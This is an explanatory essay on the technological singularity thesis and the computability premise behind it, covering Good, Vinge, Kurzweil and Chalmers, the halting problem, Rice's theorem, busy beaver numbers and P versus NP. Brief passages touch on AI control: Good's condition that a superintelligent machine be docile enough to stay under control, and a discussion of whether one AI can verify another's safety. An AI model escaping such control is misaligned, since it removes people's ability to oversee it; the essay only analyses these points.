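# The technological singularity thesis and whether all significant questions are computable

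## What the singularity thesis claims and what it assumes

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which machines become more intelligent than people and begin to advance technology faster than people can follow. The singularity thesis is that accelerating technology will lead to this point, and that the greater intelligence will end humans' biological limits, especially those on intelligence and lifespan. Writers on technology borrowed the word "singularity" from mathematics and physics for a future that they thought present ideas could not describe. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no defined value, such as x = 0 for the function 1/x. Physicists use the word for the centre of a black hole, where their equations break down.

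Most disputes over the thesis concern whether and when such machines will come. But greater intelligence can end ageing only if ageing is a problem that intelligence can solve. If the intelligence is a computer's, computation must be able to solve it. The computability premise generalizes this assumption to every significant problem, though defenders of the thesis seldom state it.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

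Irving John Good, a British statistician who had broken codes alongside Alan Turing in the Second World War, made the core argument in 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than any person could, that machine could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often cut that condition from the quotation. Good thought it more probable than not that somebody would build such a machine before the year 2000.

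Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, named the idea in the 1980s and gave its best-known statement at a NASA-sponsored symposium a decade later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) listed four ways superhuman intelligence might arise: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if this happened before 2005 or after 2030. He expected the human era to end, thought human extinction possible, and argued that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits.

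The hopeful half of the thesis comes mainly from the American inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) predicted that people would merge with computers. Tiny robots in the brain's capillaries would link neurons to computers, the computing part of each mind would keep growing while the biological part stayed fixed, and before long most human thought would be nonbiological. Kurzweil considers the result human. He also predicted that people would be able to live as long as they want, which he notes is slightly different from living forever. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) keeps his earlier dates. He expects that by 2029 a machine will pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges exchanging typed messages cannot tell it from a person. He places the singularity around 2045, when people will have extended their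 minds "many millions-fold". Both dates depend on growth curves for computing power, and his lifespan claim also depends on predictions about medicine.

Kurzweil uses "singularity" as a metaphor, and his growth rates stay finite. There is also a literal version. Suppose that computer designers double the speed of computers every two years, and that the designers are themselves computers. After the first doubling, the designers work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total time is 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, so infinitely many doublings would fit within four years. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers describes this "speed explosion" and grants that physics forbids it. But he thinks the physical limits probably lie far above human ability, so a process that stopped at them would still far exceed it. He uses "singularity"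 for Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not a speed explosion accompanies it.

By 2026 several technology executives were saying that the singularity was already under way. *Welcome to the singularity* (Kahn, 2026) collects statements from Elon Musk in January, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman in July, Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark in October, and Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, who told investors in August that the world had entered the singularity on January 1. Their definitions vary. Clark, who cited Vinge, means AI that speeds up science until people struggle to keep pace. *Stripe 拒絕 IPO 策略* (林, 2026) reports that Stripe means a huge turning point in long-term trends, such as a marked rise in the founding of companies. Incorporations through Stripe's Atlas service have more than doubled. But company formation could boom without anyone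 living longer, so the Collisons could be right even if Kurzweil's version of the singularity is wrong.

### The argument in steps

Chalmers set out the intelligence explosion as an argument with three premises. The first is that there will be AI as intelligent as an average human. The second is that, if so, there will soon be AI more intelligent than any human. The third is that, if so, there will soon be AI as far beyond the cleverest human as that human is beyond a mouse. Each premise has exceptions for disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention. The conclusion is that superintelligence will exist. The singularity thesis extends this argument, and with Kurzweil's additions it runs roughly as follows.

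1. Computers keep getting faster and cheaper.
2. With enough computing power and the right programs, machines match human intelligence and then exceed it.
3. Those machines design more intelligent machines, which do the same in turn, until there is superintelligence.
4. Superintelligent machines solve the problems that have defeated people, including how bodies age and how brains work.
5. People apply the solutions to themselves, and the biological limits on thought and lifespan end.

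Moving from step 1 to step 2 takes more than speed. Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run very fast through a thousand years of dog life, would ever reach a human insight. In 2010, Chalmers thought that software was the bottleneck, so forecasts based on hardware were a poor guide.

Step 2 also raises the question of whether a computer can have a mind, on which Vinge and Chalmers disagree, though both are sympathetic to the thesis. Vinge conceded that the singularity might never come if the philosopher John Searle or the physicist Roger Penrose was right in arguing against machine minds. Chalmers replied that a superintelligent machine need not be a computer. If brains exploit some physical process that no algorithm captures, engineers could in time build devices that exploit it too. His reply is logically sound and saves the intelligence explosion, but it weakens the basis for Kurzweil's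 dates. Those depend on the falling cost of ordinary computing, which would be little help in predicting when the new devices will arrive. Kurzweil's merger is even more vulnerable because, as The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of* observes, he assumes that the subjective self is a product of computation. Without that assumption, a person whose thinking had moved mostly onto computers might not have survived the move.

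The largest gap is between steps 3 and 4. That one being is far more intelligent than another does not show that any particular problem has a solution. A mathematician is far more intelligent than a mouse but still cannot square the circle with ruler and compass, which Ferdinand von Lindemann proved impossible in 1882. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, predicted that "all the problems of science and technology will be handed over to machines", but did not address whether the machines could solve them. Kurzweil (2005) comes closest to stating the premise openly in *The Power of Ideas*, the prologue to his book, where he writes that for every quandary "there is an idea that can enable us to prevail", and that people can find it. His examples include business, health, relationship difficulties and the great social and cultural challenges of the time. Taken alone,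 this is a faith in ideas, whoever has them, but it becomes a claim about computation in the next chapter, where Kurzweil adds that information technologies will come to include all human knowledge and skill, including moral intelligence.

The singularity thesis also assumes that progress consists of thinking. Kurzweil writes that scientists who were a million times more intelligent and a million times faster would achieve a century of progress in an hour. A million hours is about 114 years, so the arithmetic works on that assumption, but it leaves no time for a cell culture to grow or for a patient in a drug trial to age. Vinge relied on the same idea when he compared the singularity to the rise of humankind. He argued that people can run "what if" experiments in their heads thousands of times faster than evolution can try things out in the world, and that machines would run them faster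 still.

A defender of the thesis need not assume all of this. To end ageing, machines would have to solve the problems of ageing, but not those of number theory or ethics. The claim about lifespan therefore needs a narrower version of the computability premise than Kurzweil's wider promises do.

### From Leibniz to Turing

The hope behind the premise is much older than computers. In the late seventeenth century, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz planned a universal notation that would give each simple concept its own sign and express complex thoughts as combinations of signs. Reasoning would become a kind of arithmetic, and errors in reasoning would show up as errors in calculation. He wrote that two philosophers who disagreed would take up their pens and say to each other, "Let us calculate." He intended the method for law, morals and metaphysics as well as mathematics.

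David Hilbert, the leading German mathematician of the early twentieth century, had a narrower and much more exact hope. In 1900 he told a congress in Paris that he was convinced every definite mathematical problem can be settled, and he counted a proof that a task is impossible as one way of settling it. In 1928 he and Wilhelm Ackermann posed the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, which asks for a procedure that takes any statement in a basic formal language of logic and determines, in finitely many steps, whether it is logically valid. Proving that no such procedure exists requires an exact definition of a procedure, which Alan Turing gave in 1936.

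An algorithm, in the everyday sense that Turing wanted to define, is a finite list of exact steps that a person can follow without judgement. Long multiplication qualifies, but a recipe that ends with "season to taste" doesn't, because the cook has to decide how much seasoning to add. Turing pictured a clerk working on squared paper, who looks at a few symbols at a time and whose next move depends only on those symbols and his current state of mind, which is one of a limited number. He reduced this to a tape of squares, as long as the work requires, and a device that sits over one square at a time and follows a finite table of rules. Given the current state and the symbol on the square, a rule specifies which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next. The device, with its tape and table, is a Turing machine.

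A very small Turing machine adds 1 to a binary number. It starts at the rightmost digit and needs only two rules. If it reads a 1, it writes 0, moves left and repeats. If it reads a 0 or an empty square, it writes 1 and stops. Given 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two digits to 0 and the next to 1, leaving 1100 (twelve). Machines with larger rule tables can carry out any calculation that a modern computer can. Turing also designed a universal machine, which reads the rule table of any other machine as symbols on its tape and imitates that machine. A laptop is a universal machine with a limited tape, so it can take on a new task with new software and no new wiring.

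A family of questions, such as "Is n a prime number?" for every whole number n, is computable if one algorithm always finishes with the right answer to each of them. Any single yes-or-no question is trivially computable, because either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" is correct, even if nobody knows which. Turing used his definition of computability to prove that no algorithm exists for some families of questions, including Hilbert's decision problem.

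Turing's proof matters beyond his own device only if the device, now called a Turing machine, can work out whatever a person can work out by following exact steps. The claim that it can is the Church–Turing thesis, named after Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* gives a common wording in terms of "effective" computation, which means the same thing. Nobody can prove the thesis as a theorem, because "following exact steps" is an informal idea. The main evidence for it is that very different definitions of computation agree. Church's definition looked nothing like Turing's, but the two cover exactly the same functions, as does every serious alternative proposed in the decades that followed.

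People often take the thesis to cover much more than this. In *AI and the Church-Turing Thesis* (2012), the mathematician Richard Elwes considers the argument that an electrochemical brain might have different powers from an electric circuit, and replies that it overlooks how robust the notion of computability is. But this robustness applies to methods that work by exact steps, and whether a brain works that way is in dispute. In *The Broad Conception of Computation*, Copeland, a philosopher who specialises in Turing, calls it a myth that Turing set a limit on what any machine could compute. He notes that neither Turing nor Church even stated such a limit, and he describes hypothetical machines that would exceed it.

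The stretched version is the one that entered writing about the singularity. Kurzweil (1992), in *The Paradigms and Paradoxes of Intelligence, Part 2*, gave the Church–Turing thesis as the claim that if no Turing machine can solve a problem, human thought cannot solve it either. He drew from it a "positive side", that machines will ultimately be able to do whatever people can do by intelligence. He fairly called this a conjecture, but it is about minds, whereas the standard thesis is about clerks following rules. In the same article he accepted that some questions have answers that neither machines nor people can ever find, so he does not believe that every problem is computable. His premise has to be about the problems that matter, and much depends on what counts as "significant".

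### Five readings of the premise

"Computation can solve every significant problem" can mean at least five things, and people who argue about it often have different ones in mind.

1. **Answers in principle.** For every significant family of questions there is an algorithm that always finishes with the right answer, however long it takes. Example: will a given computer program ever stop running?
2. **Answers with feasible resources.** The significant questions are also tractable, meaning that an algorithm can answer them with time and memory that people could really have. Example: if both sides play perfectly, does White win at chess? A program that went through every line of play would find out, but nobody could wait for it.
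3. **Minds.** Thinking is a form of computation, a view known as computationalism, so the right program would have a mind. Example: would a detailed copy of a person's brain, running on a computer, understand a joke?
4. **Thinking without experiment.** Enough reasoning about what people already know will give the answer, with no new trials or measurements. Example: does a new drug lengthen human life?
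5. **Values.** Computation can settle what is good or right as well as what is true. Example: should a country spend its next billion on extra years for the old or on schools for the young?

Only one of these claims follows directly from another. Anyone who thinks that machines can answer the significant questions with feasible resources must also think that they can answer them in principle. The reverse does not follow, since someone can accept that perfect chess play is computable in principle but deny that it is computable with feasible resources. Computationalism gives no reason to believe that every question has a computable answer, because if minds are computers, then minds cannot answer the questions that no computer can answer. The claim about experiment is independent for a different reason, which is that an algorithm needs input. Even a perfect program for predicting the effects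 of drugs is useless until somebody has measured the inputs it needs.

In a reply to a book that calls the singularity impossible, the computer scientist Rapaport describes the whole field of AI as an inquiry into whether cognition is computable. That question is only about minds. Even if the answer were a firm yes, the drug would still have to be tested and the billion spent. In 1959 Good expected machines to take over all of science and technology, but he wrote that the important thing would be for people to give them the aim of serving human beings.

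## Proofs that some questions have no algorithm

The broadest version of the computability premise is that every significant family of questions has an algorithm that always finishes with the right answer. Without the word "significant", the claim is false, as mathematicians proved in 1936. The counterexamples range from a question about computer programs to questions in physics. How much they matter to the singularity thesis depends on whether anybody needs the answers.

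### The halting problem

A program that counts from 1 to 10 stops, but one that counts upwards from 1 until it reaches a negative number runs forever. The halting problem is the task of determining, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop. Running the program answers the question only if it stops, because a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or never.

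No algorithm solves the halting problem. The proof relies on the fact that programs are text, so one program can take the text of another as input. Turing's universal machine does this, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *PHYS771 Lecture 3*, describes it as a lemma on the way to this result.

1. Suppose that somebody has written a program called Halts. It takes the text of any program, together with an input, and always finishes with the correct answer, "stops" or "runs forever".
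2. Use Halts to build a second program, called Contrary. Contrary takes the text of a program P and runs Halts to find out what P would do with its own text as input.
3. If the answer from Halts is "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. Now run Contrary on its own text. If Halts gives the answer "stops", Contrary loops forever, so the answer is wrong. If Halts gives the answer "runs forever", Contrary stops, so the answer is wrong again.
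5. Halts was supposed to be right every time. Everything else in Contrary is easy to write, so the fault must lie with Halts, and no such program can exist.

Lloyd (2013), in *Uncomputability and physical law*, compares the argument to the ancient paradox of a man who says that he is lying. The argument doesn't depend on how fast Halts runs, how much memory it has or who wrote it, so a version written by a superintelligent machine would fail too.

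In 1951 the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended the halting result to other properties of what programs do, as opposed to how their text looks. By Rice's theorem, if some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether it has the property. One such property is doubling whatever number the program receives. Given any program M, we can write a new program that first runs M and then, if M stops, doubles its own input. The new program is a doubler if M stops, and otherwise it never outputs anything. An algorithm that recognised every doubler would therefore solve the halting problem.

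Rice's theorem rules out a checker that gives the right answer for every program. An engineer who wants one safe program can still reject those that a checker cannot handle and keep one that comes with a proof. *Межа суперінтелекту* (2026), a Ukrainian news article from InternetUA, therefore reads too much into the theorem when it concludes that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees its safety. Whether anybody can find a safety proof for a large AI system is a hard practical question that the theorem doesn't answer.

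### From programs to proofs

Five years before Turing's paper, the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel found a limit on proof. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of deduction exact enough for an algorithm to check whether a proof is valid. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, there is some statement of arithmetic that nobody can prove or refute within that system. (Gödel's proof assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936.) Fenner (2007), in *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem for Computer Users*, calls such a statement "undecidable", as many logicians do. The same word also describes families of questions that have no algorithm, so it is clearer to call a single statement "independent" of the axioms.

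In *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, Aaronson uses the halting problem to give a short proof of a slightly weaker version. Suppose that a formal system is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, and that for every program M it contains either a proof that M stops or a proof that M runs forever. Then anybody could solve the halting problem by going through all possible proofs, shortest first, until one of the two turned up. The search would always end, and its result would be true because the system is sound. Since no algorithm can solve the halting problem, no such system exists.

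The unsettled cases are all programs that run forever, because if a program stops, a record of its run proves that it does. So for any sound set of axioms, there is a program that never stops, but nobody can prove from those axioms that it never stops. Wolchover (2026) writes in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?* that mathematics can never have a "theory of everything". That is true of any fixed set of axioms, but mathematicians can add more.

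### The busy beaver numbers

In 1962 the mathematician Tibor Radó looked for a very simple example of something that no algorithm can compute. He considered all the Turing machines with n states that use only the symbols 0 and 1, each started on a tape full of 0s. Some run forever. Among those that stop, the largest number of steps that any machine makes is the busy beaver number S(n).

A one-state machine reads a 0, and its rule either stops it after one step or moves it to a neighbouring square. There it reads another 0 in the same state, so the same rule applies and it keeps moving forever. So S(1) = 1. The next values are S(2) = 6, S(3) = 21 and S(4) = 107.

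No algorithm gives S(n) for every n, because such an algorithm would solve the halting problem. To find out whether an n-state machine stops, one could calculate S(n) and run the machine for that many steps. If it was still running, it would never stop, because S(n) is the most steps any n-state machine takes before stopping. This method covers only machines that start on a blank tape, but that is enough to solve the halting problem, since a machine can begin by writing its own input.

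The fifth value shows how much people can prove without a general algorithm. In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. The proof that no other five-state machine runs longer before stopping came in 2024. *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) describes how an online collaboration proved this. Most of the contributors had no academic post. They reduced the roughly 16.7 trillion five-state machines to 181,385,789 by leaving out those that only repeat the behaviour of others. They then wrote programs called deciders, each of which can determine whether machines of one broad type ever stop.

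No decider could settle thirteen of the machines, so they needed individual proofs. One of them enters a repeating loop only after more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps. Xu (2024), *Skelet #17 and the fifth Busy Beaver number*, is entirely about another, whose formal proof is almost 7,000 lines long. The collaborators checked the complete argument with Coq, a program that verifies formal proofs. Radó had written in 1963 that even the fourth value seemed "entirely hopeless at present". Allen Brady, who proved the fourth value, predicted in 1990 that nobody would ever prove the fifth.

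According to Quanta Magazine (2025), busy beaver hunters had shown by 2022 that the sixth value has too many digits to write down, even with one digit on every atom in the universe, and in June 2025 an anonymous contributor raised the lower limit enormously, twice in nine days. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* lists 608 essentially different machines that, as of 30 October 2026, had not been proved either to stop or to run forever. The best known is Antihydra, which in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 1½, rounding down: 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135, ... It stops only if at some point the sequence so far contains more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs forever, but nobody had proved this by the end of October 2026.

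### Undecidable questions in arithmetic and physics

Few people outside computer science worry about whether an arbitrary program stops, but some other undecidable families of questions look much more like ordinary mathematics and science.

Hilbert's tenth problem, posed in 1900, asked for a method that takes any polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients and determines whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The equation x² − 2y² = 1 has one, x = 3 and y = 2. The equation x² − 4y = 2 has none, because a square never leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4. For x³ + y³ + z³ = 33, nobody knew until 2019, when Andrew Booker found a solution with three sixteen-digit numbers, two of them negative. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich completed work by Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson and proved that the method Hilbert asked for does not exist. They showed that for every program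 one can write an equation that has a solution exactly when the program stops.

People care about such equations, which mathematicians have studied since antiquity, but they care about particular equations or restricted types. Several of these types have an algorithm, including all equations with a single unknown and all equations of degree two.

The best-known example from physics concerns the spectral gap, the difference between the lowest energy a quantum system can have and the next lowest. Physicists care about it because materials with a gap behave differently at low temperatures from materials without one. Lloyd's argument starts from a theoretical quantum computer that Richard Feynman described in 1986, with a clock that ticks once for each operation. If its program stops, the system passes through finitely many states and its possible energies are separate values. If the program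 runs forever, the system passes through infinitely many states and its possible energies form a continuous range. An algorithm that could always tell whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem. In 2015 Toby Cubitt, David Pérez-García and Michael Wolf proved that the gap is also undecidable for regular grids of interacting particles. In *The Epistemic Landscape*, Prost (2020) interprets their work as showing that, under current theory, people can deliberately design physical systems whose behaviour is uncomputable.

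These results hold only for infinitely large systems. A real material sample has finitely many atoms, so an algorithm could in principle calculate its gap to any required precision. The systems are also contrived, because someone arranged their interactions to encode a program. Lloyd thinks this contrivance matters less than it seems, because many if not most infinite systems with nonlinear interactions are capable of any computation, and he calls uncomputability "ubiquitous in physical law". But a system that could encode a hard program may not be encoding one, just as few of the laptops that could run Antihydra are running it.

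Lloyd's other example is the "theory of everything", which he takes to be the most concise description of all the laws of physics. He shows that no algorithm can find the most concise description of every data set it is given. Suppose a million-symbol program could calculate the length of the shortest program for producing any given number. A slightly longer program could then go through the numbers in turn and print the first one whose shortest program is longer than a billion symbols. That program would have produced the number with little more than a million symbols, which is a contradiction.

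Physicists probably do not need the shortest description. They want laws that are true and short enough to use, and Lloyd remarks that few scientists are trying to shorten Maxwell's equations, which already fit on a T-shirt. He also suggests that finding even one concise theory could be uncomputable where the underlying law is unknown, as with high-temperature superconductivity. His proof does not support this, because it rules out a method that works for all possible data, and superconductivity is a single case.

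### One question or infinitely many

People who apply these theorems to the real world most often miss that only an infinite family of questions can be undecidable, never a single question. One example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 with deep consequences for prime numbers. Blanchard and colleagues note that a certain 744-state Turing machine stops if the hypothesis is false and otherwise runs forever. For 167 years nobody knew which it would do. Yet "Does this machine stop?" was trivially computable all along, like any single yes-or-no question, because one of two programs, "print yes" or "print no", answers it correctly, and the difficulty lay only in knowing which one.

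In November 2026, people learned from a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that the 744-state machine runs forever. Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, describes how Levent Alpöge used Anthropic's models to prove a generalized form of the hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of code for the proof checker Lean. The proof settled one member of an undecidable family of problems, but the family as a whole is still undecidable.

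Any question with a finite answer is trivially computable, because some program prints that answer. If some drug would stop ageing, there is a program that prints its formula, and if no drug would, there is a program that prints "none". Turing's theorem therefore doesn't refute a singularity thesis that concerns only a finite list of such questions. But being computable in this sense doesn't support the thesis either, since it is also true of questions that nobody will ever answer. A defender of the thesis needs a way to find the right program and grounds for believing its output.

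Infinite families matter because, if a family is undecidable, a researcher who takes on a new case has no method that is certain to work. Goldbach's conjecture is that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A 25-state machine can test the even numbers one by one and stop at the first exception. If there is no exception, the search never ends, and its failure to find one never proves the conjecture. Lloyd considers this a familiar risk, since scientists never know in advance whether a line of research is a dead end.

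### Statements that the axioms leave open

In mathematics, grounds for belief usually come from proofs, which start from axioms. The standard axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory (ZF), usually with the axiom of choice added. Consider a program that checks every possible proof in ZF and stops if it finds a contradiction. If ZF is consistent, the program runs forever. But by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, nobody can then prove ZF's consistency from its own axioms, so nobody can prove from them that the program runs forever. Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* applies this result to busy beavers. If the program can be written as a Turing machine with k states, then ZF is too weak to establish S(k) or any later value, so it can establish only finitely many of them.

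The number k is quite small. In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Aaronson built a machine of this kind with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* shows the record falling to 432 states by August 2025 and 335 on 11 October 2026. Ten days later, after several people had used ChatGPT and Claude to shrink or verify the machines, the record was 215. The fifth value is provable in ZF, so the first value that is not provable in ZF is somewhere from the sixth to the 215th. Aaronson conjectures that it comes no later than the twentieth.

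Most mathematicians think that a machine either stops or doesn't, whatever anybody can prove about it. Whether a proof exists depends on the choice of axioms. Set theorists have stronger axioms, which assert that certain enormous infinite sets exist, and from these they can prove that ZF is consistent and hence that the 215-state machine runs forever. These stronger systems also have limits, and in February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine whose behavior one of them cannot settle. Weaker systems fail on smaller machines. A post by theHigherGeometer (2026) reports a 192-state machine, found with ChatGPT in November, that stops only if a different set theory called New Foundations is inconsistent. New Foundations is too weak to settle what that machine does, but ZF is strong enough.

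The continuum hypothesis is more contentious. Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, although both are infinite, and he conjectured that no infinite set has a size between the two. Gödel showed in 1938 that the standard axioms cannot refute this conjecture, and Paul Cohen showed in 1963 that they cannot prove it. Unlike the consistency of ZF, the continuum hypothesis has no bearing on whether any machine stops, so running programs could not provide evidence for or against it.

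Philosophers and set theorists disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis is definitely true or false. Gödel was sure it is one or the other and hoped that new axioms would reveal which, and W. Hugh Woodin has spent decades looking for such axioms. Solomon Feferman argued that the hypothesis is too indefinite to be true or false. Joel David Hamkins holds that there are many equally legitimate universes of sets, and that the hypothesis is true in some and false in others. If Gödel was right, a one-line program prints the correct answer, but no search through the consequences of the standard axioms will identify that answer. If Feferman or Hamkins is right, there is no single answer to compute. The question matters a great deal to set theorists, though no known prediction in physics or medicine depends on it.

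### What is left for machines to solve

Greater-than-human intelligence does not require a solution to the halting problem, since people have no solution either. If human thought is computable, Turing's theorem applies to people as much as to machines. Some people use Gödel's theorem to argue that human thought is not computable, but that is a separate argument. InternetUA's article presents the halting problem as a refutation of the singularity, on the grounds that Kurzweil promised machines that could solve any problem, but Kurzweil accepts that some problems are not computable.

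Even if a superintelligent machine were not a computer, a possibility Chalmers raises, it would still have limits. In *On the Computational Capabilities of Physical Systems*, Wolpert proved that no physical device can correctly predict everything about the world outside it, even if it is infinitely fast and more powerful than any Turing machine. His proof is a physical version of the liar paradox, in which two such devices would each have to predict the other. It also applies to human beings. But it shows only that every predictor must sometimes be wrong, so a predictor could still be right about nearly everything anybody asks.

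Anyone who claims that a particular problem is beyond computation needs an argument as rigorous as Turing's. Rapaport (2022) makes this point about thinking in *Will AI Succeed?* and finds no generally accepted argument of this kind. Likewise, nobody has shown that curing ageing would require solving every case of an undecidable problem, and it is hard to see why it would.

The busy beaver project suggests that general methods can settle most cases of an undecidable problem. Deciders settled all but 13 of the 181 million five-state machines. That success rate overstates how powerful the methods are, because tiny machines have little room for difficult behaviour. The share of cases a method settles also depends on how the cases are counted. In 2006 Hamkins and Alexei Miasnikov gave an algorithm that solves the halting problem for almost all Turing machines of one standard design, whose tape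 has an end on one side. It works because a typical machine of that design soon runs off the end of its tape, so the result helps little with programs that people write.

Practical questions usually come with a limit that removes undecidability. An airline needs to know whether its flight software could freeze during a flight, not whether it would ever freeze if it ran forever. Whether a program stops within a trillion steps is computable, since running it for a trillion steps gives the answer. Any family of questions with finitely many cases is also computable, because some finite table lists all the answers. However, the number of steps, or the size of the table, can be far more than anybody could work through.

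## Questions that are computable but out of reach

A computable problem is still out of reach if solving it would take too long. Machines could end ageing only if the relevant problems were tractable as well as computable. Intractability is harder to establish than the limits on computability that Turing proved. Computer scientists have strong beliefs about which problems are intractable but few proofs, and in autumn 2026 AI systems overturned some of those beliefs.

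### Running time, P and NP

Suppose a laboratory has n drugs that might slow ageing and wants the best combination. Each drug is either included or not, so there are 2ⁿ combinations. Suppose also, generously, that a computer can score a billion combinations a second. Searching them all takes 18 minutes with 40 drugs, 37 years with 60, and 38 million years with 80. A machine a million times faster would search the combinations of 80 drugs in 38 years. Because 2²⁰ is about a million, each million-fold increase in speed lets the search cover only about 20 more drugs in the same time.

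If the laboratory compared only pairs of drugs, the number of cases would grow roughly as n², and the million-fold speed-up would let it handle a thousand times as many drugs. Computer scientists therefore distinguish polynomial running times, which grow as a fixed power of the input's size, from exponential ones. The class P contains the yes-or-no problems that some algorithm can solve in polynomial time. P corresponds only roughly to the problems that are tractable in practice, since an algorithm that takes n¹⁰⁰ steps would take too long to run even when n is 3.

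The class NP contains the problems whose solutions are easy to check, even if they are hard to find. In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Anyone can check a list of 300 names by looking up 44,850 pairs. But with three billion users, the number of possible groups of 300 has more than 2,200 digits, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, including the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest tour of a list of cities. A fast algorithm for any of these "NP-complete" problems would give a fast algorithm for every problem in NP, and P would equal NP. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it.

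All these classes are defined by the worst case. A problem is outside P if every algorithm for it is slow on some inputs, even if those inputs are rare or never arise in practice.

### Walsh's argument and Gwern's reply

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, turned these facts into an argument against the singularity. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, predicted machines of superhuman intelligence within 30 or 40 years but doubted that their intelligence would run away exponentially. One of his reasons was that "even exponential improvements are no match for computational complexity". If computers double in speed every two years, the laboratory can add one drug to its search every two years. Some searches grow faster still. Trying every order of 21 cities takes 21 times as long as trying every order of 20, so that one extra city would cost nearly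 nine years of hardware progress. (Better algorithms exist for the travelling salesman, but they too take exponential time.)

Walsh conceded that much of AI consists of heuristics, rules of thumb that work in practice on problems that are intractable in the worst case. But he said that heuristics also have limits, and that a superhuman intelligence will still be unable to solve some classes of problems well, "even approximately".

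He has better support for this now than when he wrote it ten years ago. One example is the problem of splitting a group into two camps so as to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the best possible result. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the unique games conjecture, which implies that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more unless P = NP. An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in autumn 2026. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Shtetl-Optimized* that, for a whole series of optimization problems, the conjecture likewise implies that getting even a slightly better approximation than the standard method gives is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP.

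The longest reply to this kind of argument is *Complexity no Bar to AI*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It responds to the technologists Ramez Naam and Nathan Myhrvold rather than to Walsh, but their reasoning is close to his. As Gwern reconstructs it, the argument is that most tasks that matter are NP-hard or worse, and such tasks can be solved only at small sizes. The best agent can therefore solve problems only slightly larger than its rivals can, so it gains only slightly more, and the long-run effect is small. Gwern thinks every step is doubtful or false.

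Most of his examples concern the gap between worst cases and ordinary ones. Programmers have found the shortest tour of 85,900 locations, and for a world map of 1,904,711 cities they have a tour within 0.0474% of the shortest possible. That is close enough for a delivery company, even without a worst-case guarantee. The known guarantees are far weaker. Computational Complexity's *When is it plausible that a result is optimal?* (2026) reports that a 1976 method guarantees a tour at most 1.5 times the shortest when distances behave as they do on a map, and that three researchers improved that factor by 1/10³⁶ in 2020.

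An engineer can also change the problem, for example by putting barcodes on the floor for a warehouse robot that sees badly. Two agents that face the same growth in difficulty can still differ enormously in speed, because complexity classes ignore constant factors such as hardware quality.

Gwern's other main point is that small advantages can have large effects. He calculates that a chess program from 2016 would have scored 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak, and so would have won about 99.8% of five-game matches. Programs have beaten the human champions at chess and Go even though both games are computationally hard.

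This is a good argument that complexity will not stop machines from outdoing people, but a much weaker one that machines will answer the questions people want answered. A chess player only has to be better than the opponent, but being slightly better at biology than other laboratories is not enough to cure ageing. Approximation also helps with only some questions. A tour 0.05% longer than the shortest possible is fine, but a proof with one false step is invalid, and an encryption key with one wrong digit will not decrypt the message.

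Fortnow has come to a view of practical problems similar to Gwern's. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he writes that he is running out of real-world examples that still seem to need P = NP, and asks what, besides breaking codes, it would offer that other methods do not. A month later he was more hopeful about P = NP and listed curing diseases among its benefits. But a fast algorithm for NP requires a fast way to check each proposed answer, and the only known way to check whether a drug extends human life is to give it to people and wait.

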